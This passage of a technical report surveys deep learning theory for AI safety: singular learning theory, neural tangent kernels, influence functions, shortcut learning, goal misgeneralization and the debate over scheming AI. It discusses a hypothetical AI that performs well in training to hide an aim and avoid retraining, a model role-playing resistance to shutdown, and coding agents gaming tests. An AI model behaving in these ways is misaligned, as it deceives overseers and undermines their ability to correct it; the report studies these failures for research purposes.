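Singular learning theory has become a research method, used outside Timaeus as well as within it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues at the University of Melbourne use the sampler to detect backdoors, and Ji's team tests it against known circuits. Cullen's team and Lakkapragada have applied the theory to grokking. These groups are not fully independent of the theory's main proponents, since Murfet taught at Melbourne for years, but some of their members are testing the theory rather than promoting it.

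The UK's AI Security Institute has come closest to using singular learning theory officially. It funded the compression study, and Lau, who developed much of that study's theory, worked there. The study suggests that better estimates could one day put a lower limit on how much information a thief would have to copy to steal a particular ability. Such a limit would help in deciding how to protect a model's weights, but calculating it requires accurate absolute values, which the estimator does not yet provide.

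None of these papers names a frontier developer that has used the LLC, susceptibilities or patterning to train a model or decide on a release. Companies disclose little about how they select training data, so some may be using these methods privately. The reward model experiment is the most likely to lead to practical use, because developers already train reward models and try to remove their bias towards length. But a rival method achieves similar gains without retraining, so developers would adopt patterning only if they found it worth the extra computation.

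## Neural tangent kernels and networks of infinite width

A theorem from 2018 gives a formula for the function that an extremely wide network will learn, which singular learning theory does not. Useful networks do not learn in the way the theorem describes, so it is not the tool it first seemed to be for predicting the result of training in advance, which safety researchers would very much like to do.

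### A network as a linear model

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output on the input x when its parameters are θ. If training moves the parameters only slightly from their starting values θ₀, a first-order expansion is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f contains the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. The right-hand side may be a very complicated function of x, but it is linear in the parameters, so training it amounts to linear regression.

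Now suppose that a gradient step raises the output on some input x′. The output on another input x changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), written K, measures how strongly training a network on one input affects its output on another. If K is large for a photograph of a husky and one of a wolf, training on the husky also changes the output for the wolf.

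With squared-error loss and infinitely fine steps, the list e of errors on the training examples follows

de/dt = −Ke,

where K is now the table of kernel values for every pair of examples, and the time t includes the learning rate. Such a table has characteristic patterns of error, its eigenvectors, which shrink independently of each other. A pattern with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt).

Suppose a network treats two training examples as very similar, so that each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. The two error patterns are equal errors on both examples, with λ = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and equal and opposite errors, with λ = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The correct labels are 1 and 0, and all outputs start at zero. The table also includes a third input, outside the training set, whose kernel values with the two examples are 0.75 and 0.70.

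| Time t | First example (label 1) | Second example (label 0) | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |

By t = 2 the average of the two outputs is nearly right, but the difference between them takes 19 times as long to learn. The third output can be calculated the same way, without training a network.

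The kernel's eigenvalues on real data can be much further apart. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimated the three largest for 512 images of handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The errors in the corresponding patterns would halve after about 15, 640 and 890 units of training time. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue has almost the same value for every image, so the network would fit the overall average early and the distinctions between digits much later. They saw this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, because the slowest patterns are often noise.

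### Why width freezes the kernel

All of this assumes that the parameters barely move. In a network with one layer of n hidden neurons, the output is the sum of their contributions divided by √n, so each weight affects the output by roughly 1/√n. If training moves every weight by about 1/√n, each one changes the output by about 1/n, and together the n weights change it by about 1. At a width of 10,000, a typical weight needs to move by only about 0.01, and at infinite width the first-order expansion becomes exact. The kernel is also an average over n random neurons, so at infinite width it no longer depends on the random initialization.

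Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. In the limit, the kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays constant during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that the weights also follow the linear model. Lee, Xiao and colleagues used this model to calculate the output on any input at any point in training, and found that predictions follow a bell curve across networks with different random starting weights. In their experiments, the linear model closely matched networks of practical size, including a type of image classifier used in practice.

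Infinitely wide networks are appealing because a researcher could compute the predictions of a trained one without building it, as the abstract of the talk *Understanding infinite width neural networks* describes. The computation requires a table with an entry for every pair of training examples, or a trillion entries for a million examples.

### What safety researchers hoped for

The two founding papers are not about safety. The hope that their methods would help with alignment was mostly implicit, and individuals made the explicit proposals in forum essays. *Recent Progress in the Theory of Neural Networks*, an early review on the Alignment Forum, described the theory of infinite-width training as arguably complete and aimed to discuss its relevance to alignment.

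*Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* (2022), by a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, stated the hope most fully. Researchers would write down the exact distribution of functions that training would produce, given the architecture, starting weights, data, loss and learning algorithm. They could then vary each ingredient and see which ones led to bad outcomes in toy problems. It already looked beyond infinite width to newer calculations that add a correction proportional to 1/width. It also expressed doubt that existing algorithms would scale to human-level AI, and so presented this work partly as practice for interpreting later systems.

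Later that year, trainees supervised by John Wentworth in an alignment program tried to use the kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022) starts with the example of an agent that learns to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training data equally well, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. The length of the shortest program for a rule is a poor guide to this bias. For example, a very short program can check whether a string has an odd number of ones, but the task is hard for networks to learn.

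The kernel offers a precise substitute. Before training, a very wide network's outputs follow a bell curve, and the trainees used one whose covariance is K. The log probability of a set of labels is then, up to a constant,

−½ Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ,

where cᵢ is the size of the labels' component along pattern i. In the two-example case, the labels (1, 1) score −0.53 and the labels (1, −1) score −10, so equal labels are about 13,000 times as probable. To forecast how a network will generalize, a researcher would list possible answers on the test inputs and pick the most probable set.

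The trainees summed up the relevance to alignment as "Unfortunately, not too much." In their small example the patterns were mostly sine waves, and they saw no way to express a question like whether a network is deceptive as a combination of sine waves. They suggested the more modest use of checking whether a lion in the snow is closer, under the kernel, to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass. Even their simplest forecasts had errors. When one of them tested more points after publication, the method predicted an output of about 3 where the trained network had no such spike. The trainee suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code.

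### Frozen features

In feature learning, neurons in a network come to respond to useful things, such as curves, parts of grammar or cats. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (2021) explains why feature learning cannot happen in this limit. The network's output changes because many tiny changes add up, but each neuron's response stays the same, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist by chance before training.

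Pretraining would then be almost pointless, because its value lies in learning features that later training can reuse. Safety training builds on those features, so this is a serious defect in a theory meant for alignment.

Wentworth objected in the comments that combinations of neurons might still change even if single neurons did not, and that a first task could at least give the second a better starting point. The essay's author agreed that some combinations change but argued that almost all do not. On this view, knowledge about eyes would carry over only if eyes affected the answer in exactly the same way in both tasks. If the second task reversed the sign of the first, the first would give it a worse starting point.

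Measurements seem to have influenced the discussion more than the proofs did. One study compared ordinary trained networks with the predictions of their own kernels at the start of training. The kernels were less accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR (small photographs) and 18% on a subset of ImageNet (larger ones). Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wentworth wrote that this moved him moderately towards the view that kernels do not learn features. This is a small but clear case of research on infinite width leading a safety researcher to trust the theory less.

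Another commenter, replying to the trainees' essay, questioned whether a theory of generalization needs to mention features at all. A prior over functions that predicted what networks do on new inputs would be useful even if it didn't describe the neurons. This seems right for predicting behavior, though an auditor would still want to know about the neurons. The accuracy gaps suggest that the NTK is not such a prior.

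Some alignment theorists have kept working on infinite networks as idealized Bayesian learners. *Generalization and Infinite Width* explains a paper written with Kaarel Hänni on which functions such a learner can acquire from a number of examples that grows at most polynomially. The question matters because two claims about simplicity are easy to confuse. It is fairly easy to prove that every function a random network is likely to compute is simple, but this could be true even if the network could learn only straight lines. It is much harder to prove that every simple function is reasonably likely. A collaborator of Vaintrob's, commenting on Chan's second essay, thinks the usual initialization scale probably does not favor simple functions in the right way, and that a smaller scale may allow a proof of good generalization, though that proof was unfinished.

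### Lazy and rich training

The two-weight network from the start of this report, with output abx, shows what decides whether features freeze. Its gradient with respect to a and b is (bx, ax), so its kernel is

K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′.

Let the target for ab be 1. If training starts at a = 10 and b = 0, the quantity a² − b² stays at 100, so training ends at a ≈ 10.0005 and b ≈ 0.1. The factor a² + b² moves only from 100 to 100.02, so the linear theory is almost exact. If training starts at a = b = 0.01, both weights grow to 1 and the same factor rises ten-thousandfold, from 0.0002 to 2. This growth causes the slow start and sudden rise of the learning curve described earlier. With a fixed kernel, ab would simply approach the target exponentially.

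Theorists call the first regime lazy and the second rich. The same contrast appears in larger networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved even though the loss fell, because tiny changes to them were enough to reduce it. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the target network's three neurons.

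Infinite width does not rule out feature learning. The lazy limit comes from dividing the output by √n, where n is the width. Dividing by n instead, and raising the learning rate to match, makes each weight move by an amount that does not depend on the network's width. In 2018 several groups worked this out for networks with one hidden layer, and later work extended it to any depth. Real networks also grow deeper as they grow wider, and according to the essay on frozen features, the lazy limit applies only when depth becomes negligible compared with width. So there is no reason to expect larger models to stop learning features.

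The rich limit is more realistic because it includes feature learning, which the kernel theory left out, but it is much harder to solve. The kernel theory could be written down in advance, whereas for the rich limit Simon and colleagues describe solutions only for particular nonlinear networks and kinds of data, with no unified framework.

### Learning rates for larger models

The rich limit produced a practical rule, μP, for scaling starting weights and learning rates with a network's width. Chan regards it as the main concrete application of deep learning theory. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only like √n. Developers therefore scale the starting weights by 1/√n. But a training step tends to push all n weights in directions that match the inputs, so the changes add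 up and their total grows like n. With Adam, an optimizer that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, the learning rate for these layers should therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Suppose a developer finds that a setting of 0.004 works best at a width of 256. For a width of 8,192, which is 32 times greater, the rule divides the setting by 32, giving 0.000125. Without the rule, the developer would have to search for a good value at full size, where each attempt is expensive. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues tuned settings on a 40-million-parameter model and transferred them to a model about 170 times larger, comparable to the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to an abstract quoted in the comments on *Deep Learning Is Function Approximation*, the larger model beat GPT-3's published scores, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the pretraining.

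It is debatable how much of this required theory. Chan explains in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that Yang's work grew out of earlier research at Google on how signals pass through random networks. Yang's work placed the lazy and rich limits in one family, which made it possible to find the scaling that keeps every layer learning. But the calculation above uses no theorem about infinite networks, which supports Chan's doubt that engineers needed one. GPT-3's developers were already lowering the learning rate for larger models in 2020. Their largest model was 16 times as wide as their smallest and used a tenth of the learning rate, though its batches were also larger. Theory probably made an existing practice more exact and saved some expensive tuning.

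### Tracing outputs to training data

Safety researchers use the linear picture more directly to estimate which training examples caused a given output. For a linear model, the estimate is exact. In the two-example case, the third input's final output was 0.63. Without the second example it would have been 0.75, and without the first it would have stayed at 0.

Nobody can retrain a language model once for each passage in its training data, so researchers approximate. Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. If z is one of n training examples, ℓ is its loss and H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, then removing z changes the output on x by about

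(1/n) ∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

For squared error, ∇ℓ(z) is the model's error on z times ∇f(z). Without the curvature correction H⁻¹, the formula is therefore the error on z times the kernel between x and z, computed in the trained network. TRAK (2023), short for "tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel", uses this connection explicitly. It uses random projection to compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, treats the trained network as a linear model, and averages over several networks.

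The best-known use in safety research is *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic. They traced the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters to passages in the training data. The most influential passages often just shared words with the answer in small models, but were more often related to it by theme in large ones, even across languages. When a model played an AI that did not want to be shut down, the influential passages suggested that it was imitating similar behavior in its training text. This matters for safety because a model that imitates fiction needs a different remedy from one that is planning to survive. But the team studied pretrained models and searched only part of their data, so the result is weaker evidence about assistants that have gone through further training.

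The method has known failures, including one in the two-example case. Once the network fits both labels exactly, its error on each is zero, so the formula gives an influence of zero, although removing either example and retraining would change the third output. This is less of a problem for language models, which rarely fit their text perfectly. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates could be poor in deeper networks and depended on how the network had been trained. Juhan Bae and colleagues later showed that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining from scratch. They better approximate the effect of adjusting the finished model while keeping it close to its current weights and predictions. An auditor who wants to know whether a behavior would exist without certain documents needs to know the effect of retraining.

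Influence functions were used in deep learning before the NTK was, so they are not a contribution of infinite-width theory. The theory contributed more clearly to TRAK and to explaining when a linear approximation should work. The susceptibilities used in patterning serve a related purpose, but they are estimated by sampling many nearby settings of the weights instead of from the gradient at a single setting.

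### Kernels after training

A kernel measured after training, usually called the empirical NTK, can contain features that the network has learned, which avoids the objection about frozen features. But it cannot be used to predict the result of training, because the network has to be trained first. *When are Neural Networks Kernel Learners?* gives theoretical support for the approach in one situation. In some networks with small starting weights, the kernel acquires its final patterns while it is still tiny and afterwards mostly grows in size, so a kernel machine with the learned kernel can describe the trained network.

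In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested whether the kernel's main patterns match known features. Lin's summary, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, describes a network with 512 hidden neurons that learned addition modulo 29. The eigenvalues fell off in two sharp steps. The patterns above the first step matched waves in each of the two numbers and were present before training began. Those above the second matched waves in the sum and difference, and this step appeared around epoch 90, when the network grokked. The second step would be of little use as an early warning because it appeared at the same time as grokking, though the match with the features improved gradually before and after.

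Lin also found interpretable patterns in Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. The evidence is strongest in the toy cases, where Lin already knew the right answer and could use the symmetries of the task to rotate the patterns to match it. A researcher studying a model whose features are unknown would have no such answer to match.

The linear approximation may work better for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, than for training from scratch. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the linear regime during fine-tuning. In one study that Lin describes, a kernel computed from the pretrained model tracked the results of fine-tuning on several language tasks. The model has already learned features in pretraining, so it matters less that the theory cannot explain how they arise. Developers do much of their safety training during fine-tuning.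 A theorem about subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, relies on the same first-order expansion. Long reinforcement learning runs probably move the weights further, and results on ordinary language tasks do not show that the approximation holds for such runs.

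## From underspecification and shortcut learning to goal misgeneralization

The neural tangent kernel did not help researchers predict which of two rules a network would learn when both fit its training data. A more direct approach is to train the network and test it on inputs where the rules disagree. Machine learning researchers who did this described their findings as shortcut learning and underspecification. Alignment researchers described a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. All three concepts rest on experiments, not on theorems or fitted laws, and most of the experiments do not identify a mechanism inside the network.

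The best-known papers on shortcut learning and underspecification appeared in 2020, and those on goal misgeneralization in 2021 and 2022. The dates and citations only partly support the idea that goal misgeneralization developed from the other two concepts.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same pattern but no better than chance on pictures without it, so it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because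 the moons were smaller, so nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule.

Only some of the rules that fit a training set also work on new data of the same kind, and fewer still keep working when the data change. An ordinary test set is a random sample held back from the original data, so it can reveal that a network has memorized its examples, but not that it has learned a shortcut.

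Shortcuts also occur in practical systems. One pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the X-ray, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions.

Which shortcut a network learns depends partly on its inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the shortcut in the star and moon task, because its architecture makes location hard to use.

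### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently on other data, and which one the developer gets is more or less arbitrary.

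Some shortcuts have a cause other than underspecification. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model would need to use them to get the best possible test score. Retraining would therefore tend to reproduce the fault. In an underspecified problem, a model that used the right rule would score just as well, and retraining with a different random seed might produce that model.

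McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already shown how large the differences between seeds could be. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a final classifier and in the order of the training examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. The worst copies had apparently learned to answer yes whenever the two sentences used the same words.

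The standard test showed little of this, since pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of its questions on average. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), however, later researchers found that the copies using grammar and the copies using word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss landscape.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in image recognition, medicine and language. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. A larger model with much more pretraining data averaged 55.5% on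 pixelated photographs, but its copies' scores still varied about eight times as much on these as on ordinary photographs.

### Competence at the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is narrower than either of these concepts, because a model can follow an unintended rule without doing anything that looks like pursuing a goal. It also differs from two other ways in which a trained agent can go wrong:

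| Failure | Reward during training | Behavior in the new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified reward | Favors something the developer does not want | Competent; scores well on the reward |
| Loss of competence | Correct | Random or stuck; scores poorly |
| Goal misgeneralization | Correct | Competent at something else; scores poorly |

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between losing competence and competently pursuing the wrong goal, using an agent in a simulated 3D world. DeepMind researchers had trained the agent to visit colored spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed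 that partner around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own rewards.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well, but its behavior must be consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model does not need to represent the goal internally or want anything.

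They also give a simple example in which an assistant learns from a traveler's past bookings by giving weights to price, stops and night flights, then books the flight with the highest total. The traveler dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, so it favors higher prices and night flights. In the table, the first three flights come from one of the past bookings, and the last two are the options in an invented later booking.

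| Flight | Traveler's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, direct, night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: price 4, direct, day | −4 | 4 |
| Later: price 9, direct, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the same flight first among the original three because it is the only direct one. In the later choice, both flights are direct, and the assistant picks the one the traveler would like less.

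Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more formal definition. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the probability of the path is an average over possible rewards:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) · p(R)

In the second, the agent is a "device" with fixed reactions and no goal, which gives p_device(path) in a similar way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the true reward is low but p_agent is typically larger than p_device. On a small grid, this method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-directedness when a simulated agent went straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when it wandered. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

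### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, rewarding them only for collecting the coin. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

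Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of them, made agents much more likely to pursue it, and moving it in more levels helped further. An agent that always ran right would have missed some of the coins in those levels, so the reward now distinguished pursuing the coin from running right. The original levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, but that variety had not separated the two goals. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins placed anywhere.

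An agent running right often hits the coin by accident, so the raw score is easy to misread. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of *CoinRun* levels, while a script that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding obstacles.

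Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned in place of the coin. They trained it with a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before it. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so anyone who inspected only the critic would have misjudged what the agent would do.

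Langosco and colleagues describe CoinRun as underspecified because the training levels do not show whether the reward comes from the coin or from reaching the right-hand end. D'Amour's team detects underspecification by looking for differences between random seeds, a test that would probably have missed this failure because it was consistent across seeds. CoinRun is more like the star and moon network, which learned the easier of two rules.

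Goal misgeneralization can also occur when the training data distinguish the goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so the data distinguished the two goals, but pursuing shields had worked well enough in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

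### Where the concept came from

Alignment researchers had described this kind of failure before either of the 2020 papers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skillfully navigate to the red objects instead, in which case "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." A training environment may not contain enough information to distinguish the intended objective from others, a problem the paper calls unidentifiability.

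Their paper appeared ten months before Geirhos and colleagues' and seventeen months before D'Amour and colleagues', so the alignment concept cannot have originated in those 2020 papers. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, August 2019) described a related framing, which Mikulik had developed with three co-authors of the earlier paper while they were working on that paper. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016.

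The later papers credit earlier work in a way that is consistent with the dates. Langosco and colleagues say that Hubinger's team and Mikulik were perhaps the first to explicitly distinguish goal failures from capability failures. They used the term "objective robustness failure" before adopting "goal misgeneralization" from Shah's team. One of their maze experiments implements an idea of Hubinger's, and another of their environments comes from a 2019 Alignment Forum post. They cite both 2020 papers, but mainly as related work on generalization. Shah and colleagues cite Hubinger's and D'Amour's teams but not Geirhos's, and they treat underspecification as part of the broader problem of robustness.

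Machine learning research supplied much of what the experiments needed, including CoinRun, the training algorithm, and the practice of testing models on altered data. The studies of BERT and image classifiers also showed that ordinary test scores leave important behavior undetermined in practical systems, which a hypothetical example about red doors could not show.

Geirhos and colleagues came close to the idea of goal misgeneralization when they argued that networks often do generalize to unfamiliar data, but in an unintended direction. But they did not separate an agent's competence from its goal. In their Tetris example, a program that paused the game forever to avoid losing exploited a loophole in the reward.

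Deep learning theory in the narrower sense played a smaller part. Hubinger and colleagues cited research by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and coauthors suggesting that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty on complexity. They used it to argue that training might favor compact policies that themselves search for good actions. Langosco and colleagues cited the same research when they suggested that agents will prefer easily learned substitutes for the intended goal. The theory makes the worry more plausible in both papers, but neither uses it to calculate which goal an agent will learn. Later arguments that training favors scheming also depend on claims about simplicity.

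The experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, the main concern of Hubinger's team, and Langosco and colleagues say so. An agent can run to the right without any internal search.

### Remedies

The most successful remedy so far is more varied training data, as in CoinRun. Roboticists were already varying colors, textures and lighting in their simulations for similar reasons, so the remedy does not derive from the concept of goal misgeneralization. It is also hard to apply to changes that developers would not think to include in training, such as a pandemic. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learned before COVID-19 to book restaurant tables for its user's meetings, and kept doing so during the pandemic when she wanted video calls.

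Another approach is to consider several possible goals and ask a person to choose when the goals conflict. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and produced two candidate reward functions. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that averaged the two candidates without asking anyone got it in 65.42%.

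This remedy draws more clearly on research on underspecification, because it extends a method in which researchers train a model to produce several different solutions and then pick one. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although the paper's title presents the method as a solution. The method also needed access to levels with moved coins before the final test, and its algorithm is proprietary. Patterning, the data-reweighting method, does not need examples on which the rules disagree.

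A better theory of inductive bias would help more than either approach. Shah and colleagues point out that, under their concept, training could produce either the intended or the unintended goal, but the concept does not predict which. They hope that a better understanding of generalization will make such predictions possible and eventually let developers favor the intended goal. They cite several theoretical studies of which solutions gradient descent tends to find, but derive no predictions from them. Shah and Varma later worked on the circuit efficiency theory of grokking, which predicts when a network will rely on a general rule rather than memorization, though only in small networks.

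However, better generalization is not always safer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of reward. If the reward model is biased, a more accurate world model will make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Applying the concept to language models

Shah and colleagues found a mild example in DeepMind's language model Gopher. They gave it ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask about. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one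 question. Calling this habit a "goal" seems an overstatement, and "shortcut learning" describes it about as well.

Their example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, is more serious and harder to classify. The model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store, despite its training to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have seen few harmful requests in that training and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues left the question open.

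This difficulty applies to language models in general. To tell goal misgeneralization from a wrongly specified reward, an investigator has to know what training rewarded in similar cases, and companies rarely publish this. The distinction matters because better ratings would correct a bad reward, but if the ratings were already correct, the model would need more varied examples or a different inductive bias.

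The same distinction applies to coding agents. When an agent learns to game the tests it is rewarded for passing, the reward is misspecified, because the unwanted behavior scores well. Gaming the tests would be goal misgeneralization if the agent had received only correct rewards and still tried to do it in a new setting. Many cases of reward hacking are therefore not goal misgeneralization.

Researchers still used the concept of goal misgeneralization in 2025, though not always in the same way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as the two general ways training for reward could produce misaligned agents, and notes that both can happen at once. It treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization. It also says misspecification is often due to underspecification, whereas Shah and colleagues associate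 underspecification with goal misgeneralization. Anyone using these terms in a risk assessment would need to say which meaning they intend.

The concept has given safety researchers a vocabulary and a set of experiments. None of these papers reports that a developer changed a model's training or delayed its release because of it. The papers also don't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their examples can't show this, because many were designed to produce the failure. To measure it, they suggest changing features that stay fixed in training, one at a time, and counting how often a model pursues the wrong goal.

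## Theories of generalization in the debate over scheming AI

More varied training data helped in CoinRun, but it may not work on a scheming AI, which behaves well in training because good behavior serves a hidden aim. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible over the next century and understands that developers will retrain it if it misbehaves. It then has a reason to do well on all its training tasks, no matter how varied they are. Its record would look the same as an honest system's, so inductive bias would determine which of the two systems training produces. Safety researchers looked for evidence about that bias in deep learning research.

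### Double descent

Statistics textbooks teach that as a model becomes more flexible, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because the model starts to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and coauthors extended this U-shaped curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and classical bias–variance trade-off*. The error peaks at about the size where a model can only just fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent.

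Fitting a curve to ten noisy points shows why double descent might happen. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all the points in only one way, and it usually swings wildly between them. A polynomial with a thousand coefficients can fit the points exactly in infinitely many ways, some of them fairly smooth, and the result depends on which fit the learning method selects. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* offers much the same intuition for neural networks, but doesn't explain why gradient descent tends to find the good fits. Double descent is therefore a pattern observed in experiments that has no agreed explanation.

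Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, discussed double descent in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* in December 2019. He reasoned that once many models fit the data perfectly, any further improvement must come from inductive bias, which he thought favored simple, fast solutions. A program that searches for good actions is compact, so the bias might favor learned optimizers. It might also favor a simple proxy over the intended goal, and perhaps even deception. He admitted that nobody really understood what the biases were.

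Readers doubted that double descent mattered much in practice. One pointed out that it disappears if developers stop training when scores on held-out data stop improving. Another expected powerful systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data. A third objection seems more damaging because it concerns what "simple" means. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, while a random walk can be smooth but need a long description. The argument about learned optimizers needs a preference for short programs, but double descent might instead reflect a preference for smooth functions.

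### Sampling by volume

A more exact account of the bias came from Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis in 2021. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random starting weights computes the function f. If someone kept drawing random weights and discarded every network that failed to fit the training data S, each function that fits would turn up with probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

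where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Mingard's team compared these probabilities with how often gradient descent found each function. In Hubinger's summary, they were fairly similar. On this view, gradient descent roughly samples solutions in proportion to the volume of weight settings that produce them.

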